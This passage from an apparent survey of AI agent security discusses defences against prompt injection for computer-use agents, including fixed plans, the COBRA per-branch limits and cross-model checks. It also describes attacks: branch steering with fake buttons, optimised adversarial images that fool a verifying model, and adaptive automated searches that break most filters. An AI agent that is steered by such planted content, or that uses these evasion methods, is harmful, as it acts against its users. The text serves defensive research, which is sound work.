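A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking, because it is unclear in advance whether a cookie notice will appear or where a button will be. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a separate branch for every case it can predict. These plans average about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's office tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, agents using them kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that were not restricted to a fixed plan.

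At each branch, a vision-language model identifies what is on the screen, and the program acts on that output. An attacker who can place a fake button or notice on the page can therefore send the agent down the wrong branch without adding any steps of their own. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In tests reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), prepared attacks of this kind succeeded 89.5% of the time against the two-model design and 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent, so separating the two models made little difference on its own.

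COBRA, the paper's own system, sets limits on each branch before the agent sees the screen. For example, if the agent should pay a supplier's invoice only when it matches the order, the branch that pays can be limited to the supplier's known account and the order amount. Software then checks every outgoing request against these limits. None of 199 attacks got through, and the agent completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the plain two-model design did.

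Within these limits, the agent can still make wrong choices that the plan allows. A fake page could convince it that the invoice matches, and it would then pay the right supplier for goods that never arrived. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if a harmful action breaks the limits in force, so it would not count this mistake in the 0%. COBRA also checks only network requests and tool calls, not actions confined to the user's own computer.

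Separating instructions from data does not help when the system's output is the model's interpretation of its input. For example, models mistook an altered picture of a dangerous acne drug for a prenatal supplement. They followed the user's question correctly and needed no extra permissions to give the wrong answer.

### Do different models fail together?

A company might hope to reduce shared failures by using models from several developers. In a simple chain, where each model does a different job, this doesn't help much. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of fooling each of three models, the chance of fooling at least one is

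1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

When a system acts only if two models agree about an input, it helps to use models that differ from each other. Suppose an attack fools each model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools both 1% of the time. If 60% of the inputs that fool the first model also fool the second, it fools both 6% of the time, so adding the second model removes only 40% of the risk.

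The transfer results suggest that 60% is sometimes realistic. O-Attack's optimised pictures fooled ten commercial models 77.1% of the time on average, so many pictures must have fooled several of them. Transfer rates among deepfake detectors were much lower, but they rose when two detectors shared a design or pretraining. A second model is therefore most useful if its design and pretraining differ from the first model's, which a different brand name does not guarantee. The drawback of requiring agreement is that a false alarm from either model stops a legitimate action.

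Foerster and colleagues examined this kind of check for computer-use agents. A second vision-language model received the screenshot, the original instruction and the first model's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers then used numerical optimisation to alter an advertisement so that the first model gave a plausible explanation and coordinates. The check can fail because such an answer resembles a correct one. If the second model located the button before receiving the first model's answer, that answer could not influence its choice, but the check would still miss errors that both models make.

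### Testing with an attacker that adapts

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including warnings in the prompt, special training, filters and hidden tests for manipulation. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to beat it and gave that method plenty of computing power. Their automated attackers proposed inputs, scored the results and used the best attempts to write the next batch. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

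Fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompt-based defences, one that marked which text to trust and one that repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. An adaptive search, in which a language model rewrote the attacks, succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Of the four filters tested, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

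People did even better than the automated search. In a competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. People may no longer be better, since GPT-Red later beat human testers by a wide margin, but they can still think of kinds of attack that no automated tool has tried.

These tests deliberately favour the attacker. The search could read a filter's confidence score, which a real product might hide, and the researchers did not limit it to the resources an ordinary criminal would use. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they do not measure how often that will happen. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since they are easy to install and stop careless attacks.

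A result of zero successful attacks needs the same caution. If 108 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks drawn from the same source could be as high as 2.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test sets no limit on the success rate of a new kind of attack. The warning paragraph that stopped self-copying prompts passed a harder test, a single fresh search for prompts that could get past it.

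CaMeL's design prevents planted text from adding a step to the plan, even if no model detects the attack. This protection still depends on correct software, as the bug that lost the labels showed.
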